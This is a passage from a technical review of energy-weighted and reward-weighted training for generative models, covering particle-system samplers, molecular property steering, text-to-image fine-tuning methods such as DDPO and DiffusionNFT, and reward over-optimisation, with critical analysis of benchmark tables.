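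This may be why clipping mattered so much. They capped the weights at the 99.9th percentile for the 13-particle system, but at the 98th for the 55-particle system, where density is harder to estimate. In a batch of 500, a cap at the 98th percentile gives the ten highest-weighted samples the same weight.

### The four benchmarks

The easiest benchmark is a mixture of 40 Gaussians in the plane. The next has four particles in the plane with a double-well energy, which *Flow Sampling* (2026) also uses. Two particles at distance d contribute

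−4(d − 4)² + 0.9(d − 4)⁴.

*WASABI* (2026) gives the two preferred distances as about 2.51 and 5.49. Four points in a plane can't all be equally far apart, so the six pairs can't all sit at the same preferred distance, and several different arrangements have low energy.

The other two systems are clusters of 13 and 55 particles with Lennard-Jones forces, in 39 and 165 dimensions. In the form given by *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* (2026), a pair at distance r has energy

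ε[(r_m/r)¹² − 2(r_m/r)⁶],

where r_m is the preferred distance and ε sets the scale. At r_m the energy is −ε. At half that distance it is 3,968ε, so a single overlapping pair makes the weight of a whole configuration practically zero.

Dern and colleagues compared their versions with two earlier methods that also train from energies alone. Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap (FAB), from 2022, moves a flow model's samples towards low energies through a series of intermediate distributions and trains the model to make the importance weights as even as possible. Iterated Denoising Energy Matching (iDEM), from 2024, trains a diffusion model. For each noised configuration, it draws several clean candidates nearby, averages their energy gradients with softmax weights, and trains the network to predict that average.

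The table shows means over three runs for two measures of quality. The first is the Wasserstein-2 distance between generated and reference samples. The second is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the reference samples, which is lower when the model gives them a higher density. Differences in NLL between methods equal differences in KL divergence from the target to the model.

| Benchmark | Measure | FAB | iDEM | Fixed | Iterative | Annealed |
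|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Gaussians | NLL | 7.14 | 6.96 | 7.05 | 7.08 | 7.09 |
| 40 Gaussians | Distance | 12.00 | 7.42 | 3.88 | 6.68 | 7.06 |
| Double well, 4 particles | NLL | 7.16 | 7.17 | 7.76 | 7.65 | 7.81 |
| Double well, 4 particles | Distance | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.27 |
| Lennard-Jones, 13 particles | NLL | 17.52 | 17.68 | 54.19 | 19.38 | 19.41 |
| Lennard-Jones, 13 particles | Distance | 4.35 | 4.26 | 7.39 | 4.19 | 4.25 |
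| Lennard-Jones, 55 particles | NLL | 200.32 | 125.86 | – | 97.66 | 100.89 |
| Lennard-Jones, 55 particles | Distance | 18.03 | 16.13 | – | 16.38 | 16.13 |

The version with a fixed Gaussian proposal fails on 13 particles. The Gaussian almost always puts some of the 78 pairs too close together, so very few configurations have any weight. Using the current model as the proposal solves most of this problem. Adding annealing gives almost no further improvement, at least on these systems.

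With 55 particles, both adaptive versions have a much lower NLL than iDEM, but the evidence is weaker than the gap of 28 suggests because iDEM's three runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 18. A two-sided Welch test on the printed figures gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the iterative version. Dern and colleagues also copied the FAB and iDEM results from the iDEM paper instead of running those methods themselves.

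Distance and NLL rank different methods first on every benchmark. On 13 particles, the iterative version has the smallest distance but a higher NLL than both other methods. One reason may be that the distance compares raw coordinates. Rotating a cluster or swapping two identical particles can change the coordinates a lot without changing anything physically, so even two finite sets of perfect samples would be some distance apart. Dern and colleagues don't report that distance, so 16.13 could be close to ideal or far from it.

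They also have doubts about the NLL. To keep the comparison with iDEM fair, they followed its procedure, which generates a large set of samples, trains a second flow model on them, and measures the likelihood under that model. The procedure picks the second model's best checkpoint using samples from the true target, which a real user wouldn't have. The results also differed slightly from the likelihoods under the original model. They plan to replace this measure in later versions of the paper.

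### Getting the balance wrong

The double-well system has only eight dimensions, yet all three weighted versions have a clearly higher NLL than FAB and iDEM. One fault is visible in the histogram of distances between particles, where both peaks appear for the iterative version but their relative heights are wrong.

The NLL gap for the iterative version is 0.49. If the target had two equally common arrangements and the model got only their proportions wrong, a gap this large would mean that it generated one of them only about 10% of the time. The real error is probably spread over more than one fault, but it isn't negligible.

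Dern and colleagues suspect that using the model as its own proposal biases the gradients, but say they don't fully understand the problem. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed version never uses the model as a proposal and its NLL is 7.76.

Clipping may also play a part. The iterative and annealed versions capped weights at the 97.5th percentile here. Suppose two arrangements should be equally common, but the current model generates one of them only 2% of the time. The correct weights are 25 for the rare arrangement and 0.51 for the common one. Since the rare arrangement makes up less than 2.5% of the samples, the 97.5th percentile is 0.51, and clipping makes all the weights equal, so that round of training does nothing to restore the rare arrangement. In practice, weights also vary within each arrangement, so the effect would be weaker, but a cap still reduces weights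 most for the samples that the model generates too rarely. The fixed version used a looser cap, at the 99.9th percentile, so clipping is less likely to explain its result.

### How many energy evaluations training needs

Energy-weighted flow matching has a clearer advantage in needing fewer energy evaluations, because training reuses the samples in its buffer many times.

| Method | 40 Gaussians | Double well | 13 particles | 55 particles |
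|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 10 million | 100 million | 600 million | 6 million |
| iDEM | 30 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion | 1 billion |
| Weighted flow matching | 30 million | 30 million | 10 million | 10 million |

On 13 particles, iDEM needs 5,000 times as many energy evaluations as the weighted method. On 55 particles, it needs 100 times as many, while FAB needs fewer than the weighted method but produces much worse samples. iDEM also needs the gradient of the energy, while the weighted loss uses only its value.

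Using fewer energy evaluations saves little time on these benchmarks, because a Lennard-Jones energy is quick to compute. The density calculations take up most of the training time, and training on 13 particles took about 30 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The saving would matter for a molecule whose energy comes from a quantum-mechanical calculation, but Dern and colleagues leave tests on real molecules to future work.

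### Newer samplers

FAB and iDEM are no longer the best baselines. Adjoint Sampling and the Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler (ASBS), both from 2025, use the gradient of the energy and no importance weights. *Bridge Matching Sampler* (Blessing, Richter and colleagues, 2026) presents another method of this kind. It generates configurations with the current model, pairs each with fresh noise, and trains the model towards a value computed from the gradient of the target's log-density. Training aims for a fixed point, as it does for the flow policies trained without weights in the previous section.

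The errors in the next table are Wasserstein-2 distances between the energy histograms of generated and reference samples, so rotations and relabelling don't affect them. The Tilt Matching figures come from Potaptchik and colleagues, and the others from Blessing and colleagues, who took the baseline results from earlier papers. PDNS is a 2025 method that uses importance weights but limits how much each update can change the model.

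| Method | Importance weights | Energy error, 13 particles | Energy error, 55 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDEM | Yes | 30.78 | 93.53 |
| Adjoint Sampling | No | 2.40 | 58.04 |
| ASBS | No | 1.99 | 28.10 |
| PDNS | Yes | 1.01 | 21.97 |
| Tilt Matching | Yes | 0.88 | 26.37 |
| Bridge Matching Sampler | No | 0.53 | 2.36 |

Blessing and colleagues argue that importance sampling deteriorates in high dimensions, and they name Dern and colleagues' method as one that relies on it. Their result on 55 particles supports this, with about a tenth of the error of any other method in the table. But PDNS and Tilt Matching, which they also count as using importance sampling, do better than both adjoint methods on 13 particles and no worse on 55. Small steps seem to remove much of the problem. Modest differences in such tables aren't reliable, since Potaptchik and colleagues list an error of 30.83 for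 Adjoint Sampling on 55 particles, about half the value given above.

Dern and colleagues' method is missing from the table because they didn't measure energy errors. They cite the adjoint samplers and Tilt Matching but leave a systematic comparison for later. The distances can't be compared directly, because the later papers use a geometric version that allows for rotations and relabelling. With that version, iDEM scores 4.69 on 55 particles instead of 16.13. The best available indirect comparison is through iDEM. The annealed version of Dern and colleagues' method matches iDEM on distance, while the newer methods beat iDEM by a wide margin on energies. Energy-weighted flow matching is therefore probably behind the best current samplers in quality, though none of these papers tests it against them.

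Gradient-based methods also have a weakness, which Blessing and colleagues acknowledge. If a region of almost zero probability separates two arrangements, the gradient of the log-density inside each one is the same whatever their relative proportions, so it provides little information about how common each arrangement should be. Importance weights do contain this information because they use the energies themselves. In principle, this is a reason to prefer weights when the balance between arrangements matters, but the double-well results show that a weighted method can still get the balance wrong.

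Blessing and colleagues also tested small peptides, short chains of amino acids. Their model learned all the atomic coordinates from energies and gradients alone. They compared the generated backbone angles with those from molecular dynamics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. For alanine dipeptide, the divergence was 0.311 with the plain method and 0.068 with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. For a larger peptide, training diverged without the penalty. Unlike the anchors used for image generators, this penalty doesn't shift the target, because a model that already satisfies the fixed-point condition doesn't change with further training.

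Later work has continued to compare other kinds of method. *WASABI* reproduced both peaks of the double-well distance histogram in tests against Adjoint Sampling, ASBS and the Bridge Matching Sampler. *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* uses the same double well and 13-particle cluster. It trains a diffusion model on samples from sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights and resamples a population over a series of gradually changing targets.

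### Steering molecular properties

Zhang and colleagues tested a different use of weights on molecules. They trained a diffusion model on a dataset of molecular structures and tilted it towards high values of a chosen property, so the energy E is minus the property. The properties were polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts the electron cloud), the energies of the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals (HOMO and LUMO), and the gap between those two energies. For each setting, they generated 1,000 molecules and estimated the property with a separately trained network. The values below are averages, in standard deviations from the training mean.

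| Property | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 | Predictor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | −0.1977 | 0.6196 | 2.2965 | 2.2956 | 0.1034 |
| Orbital gap | −0.1910 | 0.4687 | 1.7025 | 1.7129 | 0.0667 |
| HOMO energy | 0.1142 | 1.6074 | 2.7396 | 2.6798 | 0.0413 |
| LUMO energy | −0.2150 | 0.4089 | 1.7605 | 1.7669 | 0.0362 |

The control works well up to β = 3. If a property were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, exact tilting would raise its mean by 1 for each unit of β. The measured means rise by between 0.62 and 1.49 from β = 0 to β = 1, and all four rise by more than another standard deviation by β = 3.

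The properties barely change between β = 3 and β = 10. The gap and the LUMO energy rise by 0.01 or less, polarisability is flat, and the HOMO energy falls by 0.06. In the exact theory, the rise per unit of β equals the variance of the property in the tilted distribution. A rise of 0.01 over seven units of β therefore implies an average variance of about 0.0015, or a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the model follows the exact tilt, the molecules it generates in this range all have nearly the same value of the property. If their values vary much more than that, the model is no longer following the tilt.

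The fall in HOMO energy supports the second explanation for that property, because exact tilting can't lower the mean as β rises. Sampling noise could produce a drop of 0.06 if individual values had a standard deviation near 1, but exact tilting should then have raised the mean substantially.

Several causes could produce the plateau:

- The best molecules in the dataset may set a limit, since the network can only interpolate between examples.
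- A softmax over each batch caps the effective weights, so a higher β eventually has no further effect.
- The predictor may underestimate extreme molecules, because it saw few of them in training. Its listed error is small, but an average over ordinary molecules wouldn't reveal this.

Even without steering, the model's averages differ from zero by 0.11 to 0.22, more than the sampling error of about 0.03 expected for 1,000 molecules. Either the generator doesn't quite reproduce the training distribution, or the predictor is biased on generated molecules. This discrepancy is small compared with the rise up to β = 3 but much larger than the changes after it.

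Zhang and colleagues report only these averages, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The predictor returns a number for any arrangement of atoms, even an impossible molecule. They don't give the fraction of chemically valid molecules or the number of distinct ones, so a model that generated a single molecule 1,000 times could produce the same table. Polarisability also tends to increase with molecular size, so part of that rise might come from generating larger molecules. The spread of the 1,000 values, the number of distinct valid structures and their sizes would help test these possibilities, and quantum-chemical calculations on a few dozen of the molecules would check the predictor.

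## Evidence from image generation

Zhang, Zhang and Gu also used energy weighting to steer a generator of butterfly images towards a chosen colour, with β = 50, and judged the results by eye. Colour changes are easy to see, so this test can show that weighting moves images in the intended direction, but not whether the colours appear in the proportions of the tilted distribution or whether the butterflies became less sharp or less varied.

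Images have no reference samples like those for particle clusters, so larger studies measure the reward used in training, quality scores that training didn't use, and how much images from the same prompt differ. The reward alone can be misleading, because training can favor images that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Most of the studies below leave out at least one of these measurements.

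### Fine-tuning on people's ratings

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow its prompts more closely. They wrote about 2,700 prompts that specified a number, a colour or a background, such as "two green dogs in a city", and generated 27,528 images. People marked 46.5% of these as good matches. The researchers trained a reward network to predict the marks, then trained the generator on its own images, multiplying each image's loss by its predicted reward. The training set also included 16,000 unrated images, which the reward network scored. They added an unweighted loss on 625,000 images from the pretraining data.

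The weight here is the reward itself. *Diffusion Controller* (2026) contrasts this with Uehara and colleagues' loss, which uses the exponential of the reward. If the network's output r were exactly the probability of a good mark, the target would be the pretrained model's distribution given a good mark, which is the tilted distribution for E = −log r at β = 1. This tilt is mild because, at an average reward of 0.43 (the pretrained model's score on the test prompts), no weight can exceed 2.3 times the average and the effective fraction is at least 43%.

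Nine raters compared the original and fine-tuned models on 120 prompts, half of which named objects absent from the rated images. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven raters found that the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. The original did slightly better on image quality, with 15% against 10%. The next table shows how the choice of training images affected the predicted reward and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on a standard set of photographs.

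| Training images | Predicted reward | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Rated | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| Rated and unrated | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| Rated, unrated and pretraining | 0.79 | 16.76 |

Because the weights were so mild, most of the drop in image quality probably came from the narrow set of training images. Broader data reversed about three quarters of the drop without lowering the reward.

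Selecting the best of the original model's images gave much of the benefit of fine-tuning without any training, though it required generating four images for each one kept. Lee, Liu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest predicted reward. The selected images clearly matched the prompt better than random samples from the same model in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. When the fine-tuned model's images were compared directly with the selected ones, they won on prompt matching in 20% of comparisons and lost in 10%, but won on quality in only 3% and lost in 20%. The fine-tuned model also sometimes produced oversaturated colours, repeated objects and less varied images for the same prompt, although Lee, Liu and colleagues didn't measure diversity.

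### Policy gradients against weighted regression

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) compares several rounds of the weighting with a new method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). DDPO treats each denoising step as an action. The sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step, so the probability of each step has an exact formula. Training raises the probability of steps that led to above-average rewards and lowers it for the others.

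The experiments compared DDPO with two weighted baselines. One weighted images by a softmax of the rewards for each prompt, with β = 0.2, and the other kept the best tenth of the images with equal weights. All methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained on three rewards, one for small JPEG files, one for large JPEG files, and one given by an aesthetic predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks, and the two baselines did about equally well. The comparison covers only the trained rewards, so it doesn't show which method better preserved quality or variety.

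Black and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. The first is stale data. The weighted methods collected 10,000 images per round and trained on them for 400 steps, while DDPO collected only 256 at a time. After 50,000 images, the weighted methods had therefore completed five rounds and DDPO about 195. To test this explanation, Black and colleagues shortened the rounds of the weighted method. Shorter rounds improved results up to a point and then made them worse, and the method never matched DDPO, so stale data can explain only part of the gap.

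Their other reason is that weighted regression should raise the log-likelihood of good images, but the denoising loss only gives a bound on it. They conclude that the procedure lacks a theoretical justification for diffusion models. That conclusion is too strong, because Zhang, Zhang and Gu's later proof doesn't need the loss to equal the log-likelihood. The objection still partly applies to a network that fits imperfectly.

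The settings may also have mattered. At β = 0.2, an image that scores one point higher on the aesthetic scale, which runs from 1 to 10, gets only 22% more weight. But the baseline that kept only the best tenth selected much more strictly and did no better, so weak weighting can't be the whole explanation. Results also deteriorated after the first round when the network was trained without classifier-free guidance but sampled with it, so Black and colleagues trained the guided prediction instead.

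DDPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so images that score below average get negative weights. Neither weighted baseline could assign negative weights, and the effect of this difference remains untested.

### What a negative weight does

A small positive weight still trains the network to reproduce a bad sample, only less strongly. At a noised point that could have come only from bad samples, the small weight cancels out, and the network learns to predict them as accurately as before. A negative weight pushes the prediction away from bad samples.

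The toy data, in which +1 is wanted and −1 is not, show the effect at the noised value 0 and t = 0.5. Both clean values are equally likely there, and their conditional velocities are −2 and 2.

| Weight of +1 | Weight of −1 | Best velocity | Implied clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −6 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | None | None |

The prediction always lies between the clean values in the data if the weights are non-negative, but a negative weight can move it outside them, as scaled guidance can. In the last row, the squared terms cancel and leave a loss of 4v, which falls without limit as v becomes more negative. The loss also has no minimum when the average weight at a point is below zero, which happens very often with centred rewards, whose average over all samples is zero.

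Adding an anchor term, κ(v − v_old)², to the last row restores the minimum. With an old velocity of 0, the best velocity is −2/κ. At κ = 1 the implied clean value is 1, and at κ = 0.5 it is 2, which is already outside the data. So the anchor determines how far the model moves away from bad samples, as well as slowing training.

### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, built the anchor into the loss. Their method generates 24 images for each prompt, subtracts the average reward for the prompt, divides by a scale, and clips the result to lie between −1 and 1. Call this number a, and let r = (1 + a)/2. The loss for one image is

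r ‖v⁺ − uₜ‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − uₜ‖²,

where v⁺ = v_old + b(v − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − b(v − v_old). The coefficient b is a setting, and v_old belongs to the model that generated the images. Zheng and colleagues present v⁺ and v⁻ as the velocities of two implicit models, one for good images and one for bad. Multiplying out the squares gives a simpler form. Up to a constant, the loss is

‖b(v − v_old) − a(uₜ − v_old)‖².

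An image with an average reward has a = 0, so training on it only keeps the model where it is. An image with an above-average reward moves the model's velocity towards that image's velocity, and one with a below-average reward moves it away. The term b²‖v − v_old‖² penalises moving v away from v_old, so the loss always has a minimum.

With unlimited data and capacity, and if the old model is exact, that minimum is

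v = v_old + (2/b) Cov(r, uₜ | xₜ).

In Tilt Matching, the same covariance, with −E in place of r, gave the change in velocity for a small increase in β. To first order, DiffusionNFT therefore applies an exponential tilt by the rewards r, with strength 2/b. Zheng and colleagues set b to 1 or 0.1, which gives a strength of 2 or 20. First-order formulas are inaccurate over steps that large, so the minimum doesn't generally give a tilted distribution.

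Without the loss on v⁻, rewards collapsed almost at once. Part of the reason may be that a model's own samples are imperfect. If all images for a prompt get the same reward, a is zero for all of them and DiffusionNFT doesn't change the model. A loss with only positive weights would still train the model to imitate these images, including their flaws, and the flaws could build up from round to round. But Fan and colleagues' reward-weighted flow matching, which also uses only positive weights, raised its reward on Stable Diffusion 3 even without a penalty.

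Bobrin and colleagues derive a related correction that starts from ordinary positive weights. It draws half of the samples from p and half from q, and replaces the training target by

v_old + (w − 1)/(w + 1) · (uₜ − v_old).

A sample with the average weight of 1 again causes no change. However, perfect training on these targets gives an equal mixture of p and q instead of q. The experiments did not use this correction.

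Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards, including GenEval, OCR and PickScore (a model of human preferences). They compared the result with Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method for flow models, which trained on one reward at a time. The training rewards did not include the aesthetic score or ImageReward.

| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
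|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Pretrained, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

Scores that weren't used as training rewards rose along with those that were, which is good evidence against crude exploitation of a single reward. It isn't conclusive, because ImageReward and PickScore both predict human preferences and may share errors. The fair baseline is the pretrained model with guidance, since people normally use it that way. The gain on GenEval over that baseline is 0.31, compared with 0.70 over the model without guidance. In tests on single rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

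The main results include no measure of diversity. This is a serious gap because RAM, a similar method, lost a lot of diversity when Passaro, Lee and colleagues tested it on the same base model.

DiffusionNFT also has no anchor to the pretrained model. Its v_old is a moving average of the model being trained. Replacing v_old with the new model after each round made early progress fast but training unstable, while updating the average very slowly made training impractically slow. As with any method anchored only to a previous model, the final strength depends on when training stops.

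### How signed regression relates to policy gradients

RAM has the anchor that DiffusionNFT lacks. In the form that Passaro and colleagues use, each training step moves the velocity in the direction

κ(v_pre − v) + ηA(uₜ − v_old),

where v_pre is the pretrained velocity, A is the centred reward divided by its spread, and κ and η are settings. The second term doesn't contain v, so a negative A can't make the push grow as the model moves. If training settles, v = v_pre + (η/κ) Cov(A, uₜ | xₜ), with the covariance taken under the final model. An exact tilt would instead add up the covariances at every strength from zero to the final one. The two agree closely only when the tilt is weak.

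Passaro and colleagues also explain how such a method follows from policy gradients. A policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each image's log-likelihood by its centred reward. The log-likelihood is too hard to compute for diffusion and flow models, so the method uses the negative of the flow-matching loss instead. With suitable weights on noise levels, this is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, up to a constant. Raising the bound for a good image raises the minimum its likelihood can take, but lowering the bound for a bad image may leave its likelihood unchanged. Black and colleagues' objection about bounds therefore applies more strongly to negative weights than to the positive ones they tested.

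*Reward Score Matching*, by Lee, Chang and colleagues, describes a wider range of methods with a common loss, in which the network regresses towards the pretrained score plus an estimate of the exact push, −∇Eₜ(x). The methods differ mainly in how they estimate this push. Some differentiate the reward, which gives estimates with low variance but a large bias at high noise. DDPO and Flow-GRPO use only the value of the reward, multiplied by the noise that the sampler added at that step. These estimates are unbiased, but their variance grows as the image becomes clean. By choosing how much computation to use at each noise level, Lee, Chang and colleagues reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute of an earlier policy gradient method.

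They describe DiffusionNFT as closely related through reward-weighted regression, but not exactly reducible to their loss. One difference between the methods is the source of the noise. DDPO and Flow-GRPO train on the steps the sampler took, while DiffusionNFT and RAM discard those steps and add fresh noise to the finished image. Both procedures would involve the same pairs of clean and noised images if the model were exact, but the pairs differ with a real network and a finite number of sampling steps.

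### One weighted stage on a fixed bank

Bobrin and colleagues return to non-negative weights and a single round. Their method, Fenchel Tilt Flow Control, handles goals beyond a high average reward, such as improving the worst fifth of the images. It trains as described earlier, with frozen weights on a bank of samples from the pretrained model, but differs from ordinary energy weighting in how it finds the weights. When the goal concerns the worst fifth, the value of an image depends on which other images the final model generates, so there is no energy to start from. The method solves for the energy and the weights together using Fenchel duality, a standard technique in convex optimisation. For the worst fifth, this reduces to a search for a threshold c. The energy is zero for images with rewards above c, and for the others it is five times the difference between c and their reward. The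 best threshold is always one of the rewards in the bank, so the program can check them all.

In the image experiment, an image that falls short of the threshold by d gets an unnormalised weight of exp(−500d). An image that misses by only 0.01 on the ImageReward scale gets 0.7% of the weight of one that just meets the threshold. At this strength the method is almost a filter, closer to Black and colleagues' best-tenth baseline than to mild reweighting. If none of a prompt's images is above the threshold, most of the weight for that prompt goes to its best few images.

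The baselines were Adjoint Matching, which raises the average ImageReward, and two methods that target the worst fifth of images, Flow Density Control (FDC) and tail-aware fine-tuning. Each model generated ten images for each of 100 prompts. HPSv2.1, a separate preference model, was not used in training.

| Method | Mean ImageReward | ImageReward, worst fifth | HPSv2.1 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
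| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| FDC | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Tail-aware fine-tuning | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Fenchel Tilt Flow Control | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The weighted model scores highest on the reward that all the fine-tuned models were trained on, and it loses no diversity. It does no better than the other fine-tuned models on HPSv2.1, and every model, including the original, has a CLIP score of 0.28. Its advantage over the baselines is therefore limited to the training reward.

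The appendix weakens the comparison further. The table's caption gives standard errors over five seeds, but the appendix reports one evaluation per method, with errors that reflect variation between images or prompts. Bobrin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint of their own model that did best on the worst fifth for the evaluation prompts, but used the final checkpoint for the baselines. Their model leads by only 0.1 on both reward measures, so this choice could account for much of the difference. It explains the preserved diversity less easily, since they didn't select for diversity.

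### Molecules in the same study

Bobrin and colleagues also applied the method to drug-like molecules, to improve the best tenth. The reward is the negative of the energy from a fast approximate quantum calculation. The topology score, which wasn't used in training, ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a molecule keeps its bonds and releases little energy as its atoms relax.

| Method | Mean reward | Reward, best tenth | Topology score |
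|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 65.9 | 94.9 | 0.95 |
| Adjoint Matching | 67.9 | 94.7 | 0.93 |
| FDC | 69.2 | 97.9 | 0.93 |
| Tail-aware fine-tuning | 70.6 | 90.8 | 0.93 |
| Fenchel Tilt Flow Control | 75.3 | 95.0 | 0.97 |

The pattern is the opposite of what the weights should produce. The best tenth barely changed, while the average of the other nine tenths rose by about 10. For this goal, all molecules below the threshold have the same energy, so the relative proportions of those that are the same size shouldn't change. Bobrin and colleagues write that their model's energies stayed near the pretrained ones and that FDC had a higher mean, which fits the theory but contradicts their table.

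A similar problem appears for small molecules from the QM9 dataset, where the goal was to improve the best 0.2%. The exact target distribution puts at most 0.2% of its probability above the threshold. The best 0.2% of molecules from the pretrained model lie about 10 units above the mean, so matching the target should raise the mean by only a few hundredths. The measured mean rose by much more, from 28.6 to 29.1. The method may well have improved the molecules, but the gain doesn't show that the model reached its target distribution. The baselines also look weak, since Adjoint Matching, which trains for a high mean, ended with a mean of 28.4.

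Of five penalties compared on the drug-like molecules, KL gave the highest mean reward and topology score, while Cressie–Read-3 gave the best top tenth, at 96.3. All five used the same penalty coefficient, but the amount of steering it produces depends on the penalty, so the differences may reflect the strength of the steering as much as the shape of the weights.

### How much time the method saves

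Bobrin and colleagues claim that their method is 10 to 20 times faster than earlier fine-tuning, but the speedup depends on whether the time needed to create the sample bank is counted.

| Benchmark | Weighted training | Including the bank | Fastest baseline, including any bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.0 hours | 47.8 hours | 82.3 hours |
| Small molecules | 41 seconds | 58 minutes | 12 hours |
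| Drug-like molecules | 2.4 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2.2 hours |

For images, the speedup falls from a factor of 20 to 1.7 when the time to build the bank of 80,000 images is included. For small molecules, the method is still 12 times as fast as the quickest baseline with the bank included. For drug-like molecules, it is slower than Adjoint Matching, which needs no bank. These figures compare fixed training budgets, not the time needed to reach the same quality.

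Reusing the bank of samples saves more computation when someone wants several models from the same generator. A second preference for Stable Diffusion would need new scores, new weights and about four more hours of training. This works only if the bank contains enough samples that satisfy the new preference.

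## Flawed energies and rare unwanted outputs

A model that matches the tilted distribution exactly can still produce outputs its users don't want. The energy may not measure what they want, and at any finite β, unwanted outputs still have some probability.

### When the energy contains errors

Let U be the true energy of a sample, and suppose the scoring model returns E = U + e, where e is an error. Under p, let U and e be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, U with variance 1 and e with variance 0.25. Tilting leaves the covariances of normal distributions unchanged, so the earlier formula for how means change with β gives

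𝔼_q[U] = −β and 𝔼_q[e] = −0.25β.

The measured energy falls by 1.25β, and a fifth of that fall is error. At β = 4, the scoring model underestimates the energy of the tuned model's samples by an average of 1, which is two standard deviations of its error under p. Its accuracy on ordinary samples is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the tuned model's samples.

Errors of this kind only slow progress, since the true energy keeps falling. The result is worse when the largest errors are on bad samples. Suppose the scoring model is exact for ordinary images, whose energies follow a standard normal distribution. But one image in 10,000 has a flaw that the model wrongly scores as good, so its measured energy is −6 when its true energy is 5.

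| β | Share of flawed images | Mean measured energy | Mean true energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18% | −0.51 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 2.4% | −1.12 | −0.86 |
| 1.5 | 20.8% | −2.44 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 68.8% | −4.75 | 2.81 |

The measured energy improves at every step, as the theory guarantees. The true energy improves until β is slightly above 1, then gets worse. This over-optimisation would be hard to foresee from the pretrained model, because someone who inspected 1,000 of its images would have only a one in ten chance of seeing the flaw.

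*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation in image models to the same formula. If two images are equally likely under p, their relative odds after tilting depend only on their measured rewards. The tilt does harm only when the scoring model ranks the two images in the wrong order.

### Over-optimisation in image models

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of scoring models in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They generated 27,500 images for 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had three people judge whether each image matched its prompt. They measured how often a scoring model gave a good image a higher score than a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing would give 0.5. Across the three groups of prompts, the results ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 for CLIP and from 0.66 to 0.79 for the preference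 models ImageReward and PickScore. All three models did worst on prompts that asked for a certain number of objects.

Kim and colleagues found over-optimisation even without training. When they used BLIP-2, one of the weaker scoring models, to pick the highest-scoring image from pools of 16, 64 and 256, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew. A batch softmax at high β also favours the highest-scoring samples, so a larger batch can expose the trained model to more of the scoring model's errors, even though it brings the trained model closer to its target.

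He and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a policy gradient method on text rendering (OCR) or GenEval. They scored the results with models not used in training. HPSv3 is another preference model.

| Task | Version | Trained score | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| OCR | No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.2 |
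| OCR | KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.3 |
| OCR | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GenEval | KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the trained score rose sharply while both preference scores fell. The KL penalty, which corresponds to 1/β, kept the preference scores from falling but reduced the gain in the trained score. The toy table shows the same trade-off, with a moderate β doing better than a high one. A correct reward can also reduce diversity, as repeated reweighting does, so the falling preference scores are better evidence that the reward was wrong than the loss of diversity is.

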